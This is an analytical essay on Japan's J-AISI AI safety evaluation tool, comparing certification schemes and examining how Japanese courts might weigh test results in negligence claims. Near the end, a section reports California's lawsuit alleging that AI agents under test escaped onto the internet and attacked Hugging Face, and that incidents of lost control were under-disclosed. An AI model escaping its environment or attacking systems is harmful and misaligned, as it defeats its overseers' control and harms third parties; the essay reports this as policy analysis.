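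An evaluation environment needs much better tests if it is used to decide which products may be sold than if it is used to help companies find faults. If J-AISI's questions miss a fault today, the company loses a chance to fix it. If an authority used the same questions to decide what companies may sell, it could let a dangerous product through with apparent official approval, or keep a safe one off the market. Companies would want a right of appeal, and the authority would need enough staff to avoid long delays. J-AISI has a small staff and no power to order tests, so it is far from able to run such a system.

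### Why one result can't easily serve every purpose

Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot gives acceptable answers to 39 of 40 privacy questions, or 97.5%. The engineers then write 20 harder questions in which strangers try tricks to obtain prescriptions, and the chatbot fails 8 of them. Its score on all 60 questions falls to 85%. The chatbot is no worse than before, and the company now knows about eight faults it can fix.

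If hospitals could compare these scores online, the company would look worse than a competitor that had asked only the first 40 questions. If the company needed 90% to sell the chatbot, it would have good reason to leave out the harder questions, and it could do so without lying. Letting companies write their own questions is a sensible way to find faults, but it makes the score a poor basis for a ranking or a licence.

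Developers could become less candid with state testing services in a similar way. They now give models without safeguards to CAISI, partly because their agreements promise help with improvements. They might be less willing if the results could stop a release. A law could force them to hand over the models, but it would be harder to get their staff to raise concerns unprompted.

Private testing is still not enough. A company can find eight leaks and do nothing about them, and nobody outside will know. Publishing the results puts some pressure on the company to act, which is why the campaign groups distrust purely voluntary transparency. A testing body can publish useful findings without giving every company's score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, draws on two years of tests to describe how the most advanced systems are changing. J-AISI could ask users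 to volunteer anonymous examples of common faults, which would help it write better questions and give companies less reason to hide bad results.

Certification creates a different conflict, over how often the test should change. Two companies that hold the same certificate should have met the same requirements, so the certifier needs to keep its test stable for some time. Engineers also need to repeat questions to check a particular repair, but over a year or two they need new ones because attackers learn new tricks and products change. A certificate based on J-AISI's guide as it stood before July 2026, for example, would have left out the two perspectives for AI agents.

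A certifier can manage this with numbered versions and expiry dates while the public body keeps updating the tool. The certifier would also need questions that companies hadn't seen in advance. Britain's institute already lets anyone download its software, Inspect, but keeps the details of its own tests confidential so that developers can't manipulate the outcome. J-AISI's questions are public, so a certifier in Japan would have to write a separate, hidden set.

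J-AISI would probably do best to keep the present environment as a self-assessment tool and develop any certificate or official test under another name, with different data. The task force's idea would still be possible, because a company could choose to show a court its results as a record of what it had looked for and fixed, but it couldn't present them as J-AISI's judgement of its product.

### A specimen statement

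J-AISI could make these limits clear in a short positioning statement. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a British framework for testing AI in government, offers a partial model. It names its users, from data scientists to outside auditors, and explains which systems and activities it covers. It describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard" and does not replace legal requirements. But it also says it helps establish a "minimum baseline" for testing, and a supplier could easily cite that phrase to claim that its product had met an official minimum.

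J-AISI can't fine a company for making such a claim, but it can refuse to let companies use its name in a misleading way, and the ordinary law on misleading advertising also applies. The following is a specimen for the Japanese tool, not an official text:

> The AI Safety Evaluation Environment helps companies find safety faults in their own AI systems and check whether changes have helped. It is for engineers and compliance staff at companies that develop, provide or use AI systems, and outside auditors may also use it. The tool tests only text input and output, not images, sound, physical machines or the actions of AI agents. The supplied questions cover general risks, and users should add questions about the risks of their own service. A result shows how one version of a model or system answered a particular set of questions on a particular date, according to a named AI judge. It also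 includes the company's own answers to a checklist. J-AISI did not run the test or check the result. There is no pass mark. A high score does not prove that a system is safe or lawful, and a low score does not by itself prove that a company was careless. A company may show its results to customers, insurers, authorities or courts as part of the evidence of the care it took. If it does, it should identify what it tested, disclose the questions and failures, and explain what it did about the failures. J-AISI does not decide how much weight anyone should give to this evidence. Companies may not say that J-AISI has approved, certified or passed a product. They may not present a test of a model as a test of the whole system, or use scores from different sets of questions to claim that one product is safer than another. J-AISI does not collect or publish companies' results, and nobody needs a result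 from this tool to sell an AI system. If J-AISI changes the purpose of the tool, it will announce the change in advance and will not apply it to earlier results.

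## Why companies use such an environment or leave it alone

A company can read a statement like this and still decide not to test anything. J-AISI's tool is free to download, but the pharmacy chain would have to pay engineers to connect its chatbot, write questions about prescriptions, study the failures and repeat the test after every change. The companies on the Japanese task force mostly develop or sell AI, and even they found this work hard to justify.

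### What holds the Japanese companies back

Besides having no pass mark, companies lack a shared idea of what they are testing for, according to the task force's full report. J-AISI's guide treats AI security as part of AI safety, but in practice people often treat them as separate subjects, with safety covering harmful or unfair answers and security covering attacks and leaks. They divide responsibilities and test items the same way. A chatbot that a stranger can persuade to give prescriptions is both a safety and a security problem, so each team could assume the other was handling it. Task force members disagreed on the remedy, and some thought it clearer to keep the two subjects separate.

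Companies also face a growing number of laws, standards and guidelines from Japan and abroad. They have to tell customers, auditors and authorities which of these they followed and why that was enough. Nobody has clearly explained how the frameworks relate, so answers tend to vary by who gives them. Members wanted a map from the Japanese guides to the main foreign ones. The AI Verify Foundation announced in 2025 that Singapore had made a similar map between its AI Verify framework and the American guidance on managing AI risk, so that companies in both countries can reuse their work.

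Then there is the budget. If safety work succeeds, nothing happens, which is difficult to present as a return on investment. Put simply, testing pays for the company if

(p₀ − p₁) × L + B > C

where p₀ is the yearly chance of a serious accident without testing, p₁ is the chance with testing, L is what an accident would cost the company, B is any other benefit of testing, and C is the cost of testing.

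Suppose the pharmacy chain thinks that testing would cut the chance of a serious leak from 2% a year to 1%, that a leak would cost it 60 million yen, and that testing costs 1 million yen a year. Testing would then save an expected 600,000 yen a year, which is less than it costs, so the finance department says no. Members described similar reasoning, in which accepting some risk looks sensible as long as no accident has happened nearby. This calculation also leaves out any harm to customers that the company doesn't have to pay for.

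A company that wants to pay for extra testing may not know whether it should, because the model developer, the cloud provider and the contractor who built the chatbot can each regard the testing as someone else's job. Members thought contracts could help by stating who retests after an update, who responds to incidents and who supplies the logs.

A service provider has to keep following new attacks, turning them into test questions, running the tests and fixing the faults. Many providers lack the staff and money to do this, and companies tend to keep what they learn to themselves. Members asked public bodies for Japanese-language test data, clear notes on what changes in each new version of a guide, and a place to share information about incidents. They also recognized that attackers could use anything shared too widely.

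### Presenting the tool as a way to adopt AI

The task force advised J-AISI to state clearly what the tool is for, and to make companies see that it both keeps risk down (its "defensive" side) and creates conditions in which they can use AI with confidence (its "attacking" side). Several of the experts the task force interviewed made much the same point.

Before a company introduces AI, the department that wants to use it and the department that has to control the risks usually have to agree. Members said the two struggle to settle who decides and who pays. If the controls become too heavy, staff may use AI tools without permission, which is riskier still. A test that helps both departments reach a decision is easier to fund than one that only gives the risk department a reason to refuse.

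The new description would change B in the pharmacy's calculation. If managers launch the chatbot two months earlier because of a good test record, and the chatbot saves 400,000 yen a month, B is 800,000 yen. The total benefit rises to 1.4 million yen, which makes testing worth its cost.

But the managers have to find the record persuasive. If the head of risk asks whether a privacy score of 95 is enough and nobody can answer, the company delays the launch and B goes back to zero. The wording therefore helps most with the invisible return, and only if J-AISI also gives companies some idea of what level to aim for in their field. A clear statement of purpose could also reduce the confusion over frameworks if it includes the map that members asked for. It wouldn't settle who is responsible along the supply chain or provide engineers to keep up with new attacks.

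The task force didn't measure whether a different description would bring in more users, so this argument rests on how companies would probably react. Neither Singapore's testing pilot nor the British evaluation discussed below isolated the effect of wording. J-AISI could find out fairly cheaply by sending two versions of an invitation to randomly chosen companies and counting how many in each group complete a test and how many return for another. Downloads alone would be weak evidence of use, because an engineer can download a tool out of curiosity and never run it.

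### What a government could offer instead

The task force singled out legal protection as the incentive. Suppose a good test record would save the pharmacy chain 20 million yen in damages after a leak. The chain would benefit only if a leak happened despite the testing, so if the chance of that is 1% a year, the protection is worth 200,000 yen a year. Adding this to the original 600,000 yen still doesn't cover the cost. A manager who thinks accidents are too unlikely to justify testing will probably also think them too unlikely for legal protection to matter.

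Legal protection should therefore appeal most to companies that expect large or frequent claims, such as those using AI in medicine or hiring. It may give an ordinary retailer little reason to begin testing, though a company that already tests may welcome it.

Access to public contracts is a more immediate reward. If a city hospital considers only suppliers that have tested their systems, a contract worth 3 million yen a year gives the pharmacy chain a reason to test even if it isn't worried about an accident. Private customers can create the same pressure by asking for test results before they buy. In its 2024 report on AI accountability, *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness*, the US telecommunications agency NTIA thought voluntary certification could help buyers navigate the market and encourage competition over trustworthiness, if the checks were rigorous and independent.

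An insurer could offer companies with good results a discount on this year's premium, which is much easier to budget for than the small chance of a future loss. But it would first need evidence that these companies cause fewer losses, and it would also have to look at the questions behind each score.

The government can also make testing cheaper. The software is already free, so most of the remaining cost is probably staff time, and ready-made questions for pharmacies would save the chain more than improving the interface further.

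### Twelve years of Cyber Essentials

Britain has tried several of these incentives in cybersecurity. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in June 2014, certifies that an organisation has five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, control over user accounts, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the standard certificate, the organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. The "Plus" version adds an independent technical test. Both certificates last a year.

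The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, including those that involve sensitive personal data. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned in 2023, draws on a survey of 606 organisations that held a certificate or had let one lapse, a comparison group of 516 that had never had one, and 33 interviews. Asked for the main reason they first joined, 35% of users named a contractual requirement, 19% wanted to reassure customers, 17% had a customer who required it, and 16% wanted to improve their security. Hardly anyone joined mainly for the free insurance that smaller organisations get with the certificate.

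The report's summary attributes the 35% to government contracts, but the survey answer was only "a contractual requirement", so some of those contracts may have been private. *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of government figures by the security company CyberSmart, allows a rough check against more recent application records. It covers about 46,000 certificates issued in the year to June 2026. Roughly 11% of applicants named a government contract and 12% a commercial one. Almost 40% said they wanted to give customers confidence, and only 2% said their insurer required the certificate.

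The two sets of figures differ partly because the survey asked why organisations first joined, while most of the recent certificates were renewals. A company that once needed a certificate to win a contract may later keep it because customers expect it. In both sets, though, contracts and customers matter far more than insurance.

Customers' expectations can also spread the scheme down a supply chain. Pye Tait Consulting found that 61% of users were more likely to choose a certified supplier, compared with 23% of organisations that had never been certified. Only 16% of users, however, required certificates from their suppliers. A certificate can also save suppliers work. The security manager of a public body that advises family courts said it spared him questionnaires that took up to four hours each.

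Take-up has still been slow. By February 2024, after almost ten years, about 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than 5 million that could have applied, as the news site The Record pointed out. Many of the 5 million are people working alone, so CyberSmart compares the latest certificates with businesses that have employees:

| Size of business | Certificates, year to June 2026 | As a share of businesses that size |
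|---|---|---|
| 250 or more employees | 4,302 | 51.6% |
| 50 to 249 | 9,151 | 23.8% |
| 10 to 49 | 16,237 | 7.4% |
| Under 10 | 16,555 | 1.4% |

One organisation can hold several certificates, so the true shares are somewhat lower, especially among large businesses. The total number of certificates still rose by almost 20% in a year. About 85% of those due to expire in the latest quarter were renewed, so companies that join mostly stay. But the scheme has hardly reached the smallest firms, even with public contracts as a reward.

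J-AISI can't simply copy this. A British buyer can ask for a certificate because the scheme sets a definite standard. A Japanese hospital could instead ask bidders to test their whole system and explain the failures they found and fixed. That would avoid inventing a pass mark, but someone at the hospital would have to read the answers.

### Do careful companies join, or does joining make companies careful?

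British officials have used insurance data as evidence that Cyber Essentials works. The National Cyber Security Centre reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark gave a newer figure, saying certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. Clark said the government had always believed in the scheme and could "now prove" that it improves security.

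A lower claim rate among certified companies doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because careful companies may be more likely to apply. Suppose that careful companies make 2 claims per 100 companies each year, careless ones make 10, and the certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 10% of the others are, certified companies will make 2.8 claims per 100 and the others will make 9.2, so the certified companies' rate will be about 70% lower.

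This kind of selection appears to matter. Users told Pye Tait Consulting that they would very probably have adopted the five protections anyway, with average ratings between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. The evaluators noted that people may flatter themselves in such answers, but the ratings give little reason to think that the scheme transformed careless companies.

The evaluation couldn't settle the question either. The researchers considered following organisations from before certification to at least a year afterwards, but chose to compare certified organisations with never-certified ones because it was quicker and the scheme had already run for years. They gave the two groups a similar mix of sizes and regions but didn't match individual organisations on how careful they were. Certification bodies passed the survey on to their own clients, and only 6% of the never-certified organisations that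 the researchers telephoned took part.

The scheme does have some effect. In an earlier technical study that the evaluators cite, the five protections guarded against 99% of 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. Some interviewees also described changes that the scheme brought about. One large business learned through it that 500 to 600 of its machines, which nobody had been watching, were near the end of their supported life. Adding the protections clearly helps organisations that lack them, but the insurance figures can't show how often the scheme was the reason for adding them.

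The same problem would affect any claim that users of J-AISI's tool have fewer accidents. To separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the kind of company that uses it, J-AISI could offer help with testing to more companies than it can serve, choose among them by lot, and compare the chosen companies with the rest a year later.

### Singapore's private tests

Singapore has concentrated on making tests easier to arrange. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 17 organisations and 16 testing firms took part in the 2025 pilot. The applications had to be live or about to go live, and 12 of the 17 were for internal users.

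The participants had difficulty deciding what to test. They rarely used ready-made question sets, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content, and usually had to create data for their own case. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said on the foundation's website that running tests and computing numbers was easy, but choosing the tests and interpreting the results "was the hard part". This is close to what the Japanese companies said, and it suggests that J-AISI's general questions will not be enough to keep many companies using the tool.

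The pilot had no comparison group, and its organisers wanted to collect good practice rather than measure whether testing led to safer systems or more use of AI. The seventeen participating organisations were volunteers with a project ready to test. Their experience can show which difficulties arise, but not how many other companies would tolerate them.

A permanent programme followed in July 2025. Its terms, set out in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), address several reasons companies might not take part. The organisers introduce companies to testers and were working towards paying part of the testers' fees. Companies publish a case study about their methods, but only they and the tester see the results. They can also choose not to involve regulators. Companies that take part get practical help and some publicity, but no certificate and no assurance from a regulator.

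*Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) reports that by May 2026, projects included applications in healthcare, recruitment and services for minors. Singapore has since tried to remove two more obstacles. It accredits testing firms, at no charge to them, to help companies with a question that digital minister Josephine Teo said they naturally ask: "who can I trust as a tester?" (The Edge Singapore). In October 2026 the government also released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which covers the tools they use and the data they access, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026).

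### Reasons to stay away

Small companies have the least to spend on evaluation. Under Cyber Essentials, the smallest organisations struggled with the cost, time and expertise needed, especially if they had no IT staff or outside consultant. Several users also found renewal harder each year. AI testing is probably more demanding, because writing 40 good test questions for a chatbot is harder for a five-person company than turning on a firewall.

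Making tests a condition of public contracts could push small suppliers out. NTIA noted a similar concern that compulsory certification before release could protect established companies from new competitors. A public buyer could reduce the problem by asking for less testing where the risks are low and paying for some of it where they are high. It would also have to watch for companies that treat the test as paperwork, as a few Cyber Essentials users admitted doing to win contracts.

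Companies of any size may fear a poor result. Suppose the pharmacy chain finds eight ways to obtain someone else's prescriptions, fixes six and postpones the other two until the next release. If one of those two then harms a customer, the test record shows that the company knew about it. The customer's lawyers may demand that record, depending on the rules for producing documents in court. A competitor that never tested has no such record, although its failure to test may count against it.

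The task force's proposal could strengthen this fear. If courts come to accept good results as evidence of care, lawyers for injured customers will have more reason to ask for the bad ones. Companies that expect to do well would then have the most reason to use the tool, while those with serious faults might avoid it or test only what they expect to pass. Singapore's promise of confidentiality may reassure a company that worries about regulators or bad publicity, but it doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copy of the results.

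## How courts weigh testing when they judge reasonable care

Suppose a stranger posing as a customer's husband gets a pharmacy chain's chatbot to reveal her prescriptions, and she sues the chain for damages. No Japanese statute specifies how the judge should weigh the chain's test results. They are ordinary evidence, and they matter only if they help to prove or disprove an element of her claim.

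### The steps of a negligence claim

Her claim would probably rest on Article 709 of the Civil Code, which requires anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's rights or legally protected interests to pay for the resulting damage. She doesn't need a contract with the chain, but she must prove each element of the claim. *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability*, which the economy ministry (METI) published on 9 April 2026, treats a company as negligent if it could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. How much care the duty requires depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest at stake, and the attention expected of a reasonable person in that occupation or position. A judge would therefore probably expect more care from a pharmacy than from a recipe website.

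The table applies these steps to a result from J-AISI's tool. Applying them this way is an inference, since METI's examples mostly concern other evidence, such as compliance with guidelines.

| Step | What the customer must prove | How a test could help the company | How a test could help the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | The chain could have foreseen that the chatbot might leak prescriptions | The chain searched sensibly for such leaks and found none | An earlier test had already produced a leak |
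| Duty to avoid it | A careful pharmacy would have taken a certain precaution, such as checking who is asking | Results suggest that the existing safeguards kept the risk low | Results show that the safeguards were too weak |
| Breach | The chain did not take that precaution | Repeat tests show that it fixed the fault before launch | The log shows a known fault that nobody fixed |
| Damage | The leak infringed her privacy and caused her loss or distress | Tests rarely matter here | Tests rarely matter here |
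| Causation | The precaution would have prevented the leak | The chatbot still leaks in a new test with the precaution in place | The leak stops in a new test with the precaution in place |

A privacy score of 95 would help the chain little at any of these steps. The judge would want to know whether the chain had ever tested the chatbot by asking it for someone else's prescriptions, and what the chain did if the chatbot gave them.

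### What METI says about careful companies

METI wrote its guidance after companies hesitated to use AI because few court decisions showed who would be liable for an accident. It convened a study group of legal and technical experts under Tadashi Otsuka, a law professor at Waseda University. One member was Tatsuhiko Inatani, whom J-AISI's task force also interviewed. METI revised the draft after about a month of public comments.

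The guidance interprets existing law and creates no new rules. METI warns that courts make the final judgment and may not adopt its views. It also keeps its examples simple. They leave out open-source AI and cases in which the developer, the provider and the business user are three separate companies, as when a pharmacy chain hires a contractor to build a chatbot on another company's model.

According to METI, whether a company followed the government's AI Guidelines for Business does not settle whether it was negligent. But if a company has analysed its risks along the lines of the guidelines and an unusual, hard-to-predict risk still causes harm, METI says that analysis counts against a finding that the harm was foreseeable. Taking practical and reasonable measures against the risks the company did expect also makes a breach of duty less likely.

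J-AISI's tool derives from these guidelines, which suggests that using it could form part of such a risk analysis. The pharmacy chain would have a weak argument that the leak was unforeseeable, because strangers asking for prescriptions are an obvious risk and a good general score would hardly change that. It would do better to argue that it had taken reasonable measures against leaks, using tests of those measures as evidence.

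In a footnote, METI considers certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. A company buying an AI system might check whether the supplier has such a certificate, obtain the supplier's evaluation of the system's performance, limits and risks, and verify for itself that the system suits its work. A court could count these three steps as one sign of reasonable measures, but they don't settle whether the company was negligent. The supplier's evaluation could plausibly include results from J-AISI's tool, though METI doesn't say so.

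### AI that assists and AI that people rely on

METI divides AI into two categories by how people use it. "Assistive/supportive AI" helps a person who makes the final decision. "Dependable/substitutive AI" replaces some human judgment, and people rely on its output.

With assistive AI, the user owes the same care as without it. In one of METI's examples, a lawyer trusts an AI's legal analysis without checking it, loses the case, and learns that some of the precedents were fictitious. METI treats the lawyer's duty to research the law as unchanged. The developer mainly has to explain what the AI can't do and its important risks. A developer that has done this is liable to outsiders only in limited cases, because it can expect the user to correct mistakes.

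When people rely on an AI, nobody reviews each output, so METI looks at how the company built and ran the whole process. It takes this approach from court decisions on cash machines. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a bank could escape blame for a withdrawal by an unauthorised person only if it had taken care over the system as a whole to prevent them as far as possible. By analogy, a company that has chosen a suitable AI, involved people where necessary and watched for declining accuracy doesn't have to catch every wrong answer.

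Some members of the study group worried that readers would take this to mean a lighter duty. The chair agreed that the nature of the duty had changed but that it had not become lighter, according to the minutes of the second meeting, METI's *第2回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025). At the fourth meeting, a member went further and suggested that a company might be held liable for an AI agent's wrong answer however careful the company had been, according to METI's *第4回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2026).

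To put its AI in the second category, a company must show that relying on it brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a person in the loop. It must also show that the AI is accurate and safe enough, usually by comparing it with a reasonable person doing the same work. Here METI comes closest to discussing evaluation results, suggesting that the company check the AI against the standards people have had to meet in the past and then verify it where it will operate. The company should take into account the developer's benchmark results, known error patterns, and differences between test and real conditions.

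The pharmacy's chatbot answers customers directly, day and night, so the chain would probably want a court to accept it as AI that people can rely on. J-AISI's tool compares the chatbot's answers with a written policy, which doesn't show how well a human employee would do. The chain could test this itself. Suppose trained callers try 200 times to get a stranger's prescriptions from the telephone staff and succeed six times, then try 200 times with the chatbot and succeed twice. That would be encouraging, though a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

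METI's closest example is a customer-support agent for a company that sells online courses. A customer asks whether a public subsidy covers a course. The company's records show that it does not, but the agent finds a web page suggesting otherwise and says yes, and the customer enrols. METI would ask whether the company designed the system to answer this question accurately, whether it passed difficult questions to a person, and whether it told customers that an AI was answering and might be wrong. If the agent is not accurate enough to rely on, the company may be at fault for not having staff check its answers. A poor test result could therefore be evidence both that the pharmacy chain's chatbot leaks and that the chain should never have let it answer without staff checks.

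### Would a better system have caught this object?

A claimant who proves a clear breach still loses if the same harm would have happened without it. METI illustrates this with an inspection company that uses AI and an X-ray machine to look for metal in bags. Under set conditions, the AI finds about 98% of foreign objects of 1 mm or more, and people review the uncertain images. This combination is more accurate than people alone and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious mistake, the AI misses a 2 cm box-cutter blade behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a consumer.

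METI doesn't think the inspection company had to check every image by hand if it had built and run the process properly. In a 2014 dispute over a similar contract, the Tokyo District Court required inspection good enough to find most of the objects that a person of average attentiveness would typically find. The bag manufacturer would still be liable for selling a defective product, whether or not it had been careless.

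METI then imagines that the company should have used an AI with 90% accuracy but used one with 70%, which missed an object that a reasonable person would have seen. Would the better AI have caught it? METI says this may be hard to tell, but one can work out a minimum probability if both figures are detection rates for the same mix of objects. Out of 100 objects, the weaker AI misses 30 and the better one misses 10. Even if all 10 are among those 30, the better AI catches the other 20. The chance that it would have caught an object that the weaker AI missed is therefore at least

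(0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 2/3

or about 67%. It is higher if the two AIs tend to miss different objects.

Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability" for causation, a standard the Supreme Court set in a 1975 medical case, so 67% might not be enough. That figure is also an average, and a blade behind a metal buckle may be one of the objects that neither AI would find.

Courts can combine statistics with the facts of the case. In 1969 the Supreme Court accepted that X-ray treatment had caused a patient's skin cancer. It relied on a statistical link between the two, the timing and amount of the radiation, and the cancer's appearance only where the patient had been irradiated. If the inspection company had kept the original X-ray image, the consumer's lawyers could look for similar evidence by running that image through the better AI.

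Courts could also award part of the damages. Some did this for people who might have had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning. In 1994 the Osaka District Court sorted certain plaintiffs into four levels of probability, from 15% to 40%, and multiplied a base amount by each plaintiff's percentage. Under this method, a consumer who had lost 6 million yen would receive about 4 million if the probability were 67%. METI expects the method to have limited use, but the study group did not rule it out for cases where statistics are the only clue.

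The same difficulty arises when a company hasn't tested at all. Even if the pharmacy's customer persuaded the judge that a careful chain would have used J-AISI's tool, she would also have to show that the tool would have found this leak and that the chain would then have fixed it. The supplied questions are general, so the chain could argue that the test it skipped was too weak to make a difference.

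### When the record helps the other side

Companies have some reason to fear that a test record will count against them. In another METI example, a developer knows that its AI for screening tenants treats women much less favourably than men, though the screening does not require this. The developer neither corrects the bias nor tells the landlord. METI thinks a court would very likely find that the developer had failed in its duty.

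In this example, the landlord doesn't know about the bias, but one of its employees has vaguely noticed that the AI rejects an unnaturally high number of women. METI thinks the landlord may still be liable, because it could have asked the developer a few basic questions. Companies that avoid testing for fear of what they might find are therefore also taking a risk, especially once complaints start to arrive.

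A good test result also loses value over time. In a variation, the developer tests for bias before launch and finds none. Later, many people who often change jobs and share certain political beliefs about work settle in one area, and the AI learns to treat living there as a risk. METI would not blame the developer for failing to foresee this at launch. But the developer could be negligent from the moment monitoring made the bias recognisable, or if it had done no monitoring. That moment may come earlier for the developer than for the landlord, because the developer has more expertise. For the pharmacy chain, a clean test from before launch would probably help less with each month that passed without another test.

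The customer can ask the court to order the chain to produce its records. Japan's Code of Civil Procedure imposes a general duty to produce documents, with exceptions. METI expects AI companies to rely mainly on the exception for technical or professional secrets. When a company does, the court weighs the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. Another exception protects some documents made purely for internal use. A test log might qualify, but a chain that hopes to show its good results in court could hardly be confident of withholding the bad ones.

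If a company disobeys the order, or destroys a document to keep it from the other side, the court may accept the other side's account of what the document contained. If the customer would find it extremely difficult to prove her point without the document, the court may even accept the point itself. If J-AISI adds the delete function that some users want, deleting failed runs during development would probably be harmless, but an engineer who deleted them after a customer had complained could lose the company the case.

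The sanctions are weaker against a company that is not a party to the lawsuit. If the customer sues only the pharmacy chain and the model's developer refuses to hand over its tests, the court can fine the developer but can't presume what the tests contained.

Members of METI's study group worried that a company might settle a lawsuit, or even deliberately lose it, rather than disclose secret evidence, and that nobody else would then learn how to prevent the same accident. One suggestion was to let judges examine such evidence in private, as they can in patent cases.

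In the United States, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent. The rule doesn't cover test results from before the accident. Missing data can also become an issue in a lawsuit. In a Florida case over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla said it could not find certain data from the car. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered it. In August 2025 the jury held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash.

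### Precautions that everybody else ignores

In 1974, a seven-year-old boy's heart stopped during an operation for appendicitis, and he suffered severe brain damage. The instructions in the anaesthetic's package insert were to measure blood pressure every two minutes for the first 10 to 15 minutes. The doctor had followed the common practice of measuring it every five minutes, according to Japan's health ministry (MHLW, 2008). In January 1996, the Supreme Court of Japan partly overturned the lower court's decision in the family's case and sent that part back.

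The court held that when a doctor disregards a precaution in a drug's insert and an accident results, judges should presume negligence unless the doctor had a special and rational reason for doing so. It explained that the drug's maker or importer knows most about the drug's dangers and writes the insert to keep patients safe. Following common practice did not by itself show that the doctor had taken enough care.

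A court might be asked to presume negligence in the same way because a company ignored J-AISI's guide. METI calls such presumptions exceptional and says courts can't simply transfer them to AI. It would consider them only in special circumstances, such as when life is at stake or one side holds nearly all the evidence. The guide also differs greatly from a package insert because it gives general advice about AI systems that J-AISI has never examined. A model developer's warning never to connect the model to medical records without an identity check would be a closer parallel. If the pharmacy chain ignored that warning and a leak followed, the customer would have a much better argument for a presumption. Both comparisons are inferences, and a court would need to go beyond the 1996 ruling to accept either.

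The ruling has critics even in medicine. In a 2019 doctoral thesis at Kansai University, Sumie Inoue objects that package inserts are not always reliable, and that doctors with good reasons to depart from one may hesitate for fear of liability, to the patient's disadvantage. If courts treated a general AI test the same way, companies might run it even where a different test would reveal more.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the east coast. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather forecast, but few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owners of the two tugs responsible, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court formally found the tugs unseaworthy,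 but lawyers cite the case for negligence in general.

By the same reasoning, a company can't excuse itself merely by showing that its competitors don't test their chatbots. Whether it should have tested depends on what it could have achieved and at what cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand suggested that a party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. For a precaution that only reduces the risk, P is the reduction. In the earlier example, testing cut the yearly chance of a leak by one percentage point, which saved the pharmacy chain less than the 1 million yen that testing cost. But L includes the customers' losses as well. If a leak did 150 million yen of harm in all, testing would prevent an expected 1.5 million yen of harm a year, and skipping it would look careless.

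Courts rarely have figures this precise, and Japanese judges weigh similar factors without the formula. Still, a free tool with ready-made questions lowers the burden of testing (B), so J-AISI may be making it slightly harder for companies to justify not testing.

Running a recognised test isn't conclusive proof of reasonable care either. Unless a statute gives compliance a fixed effect, American courts generally treat compliance with a regulation or industry standard as relevant evidence of care, but a jury may still find it insufficient. METI takes much the same view of Japan's AI guidelines.

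### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over tests that allegedly caused harm. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

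The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than bringing an ordinary negligence case. It seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, and penalties of 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation. But the state also uses an argument familiar from negligence law, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

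OpenAI's records of earlier incidents are central to this argument. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The lawsuit is new, and the court has not yet ruled on these claims. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring.

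J-AISI's tool only exchanges text with the system under test, which is far less dangerous than letting agents practise cyberattacks. But some systems can act on the text they receive. If the pharmacy's chatbot can cancel prescriptions, a test question could make it cancel a real one. The chain would be wise to test the chatbot on a copy of the database, because a court could ask whether the chain had taken reasonable care during the test as well as before launch.

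California's lawsuit won't determine how much weight a Japanese judge gives a privacy test. In a newsletter on METI's guidance, the lawyers Shirane and Yasuda (2026) point out that companies will have to wait for court decisions to learn how much care the law requires. They advise companies to keep monitoring their AI and revising their controls in the meantime.

### Product liability, where care is not the test

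Under Japan's Product Liability Act, the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. Liability depends on whether the product had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety it should normally have had. The act covers only movable goods, so it would apply to a robot that dispenses medicine but not to a chatbot on a website.

Tests are still relevant, but as evidence of the product's safety rather than its maker's care. METI discusses a warehouse robot that hits a worker because a software bug makes it stop too late, even though its emergency stop function complied with a Japanese industrial standard. Fewer accidents in the warehouse since the robot arrived would count in the maker's favour, but METI thinks a court would very likely find a design defect, because a basic safety function failed and the warehouse operator could hardly have prepared for that.

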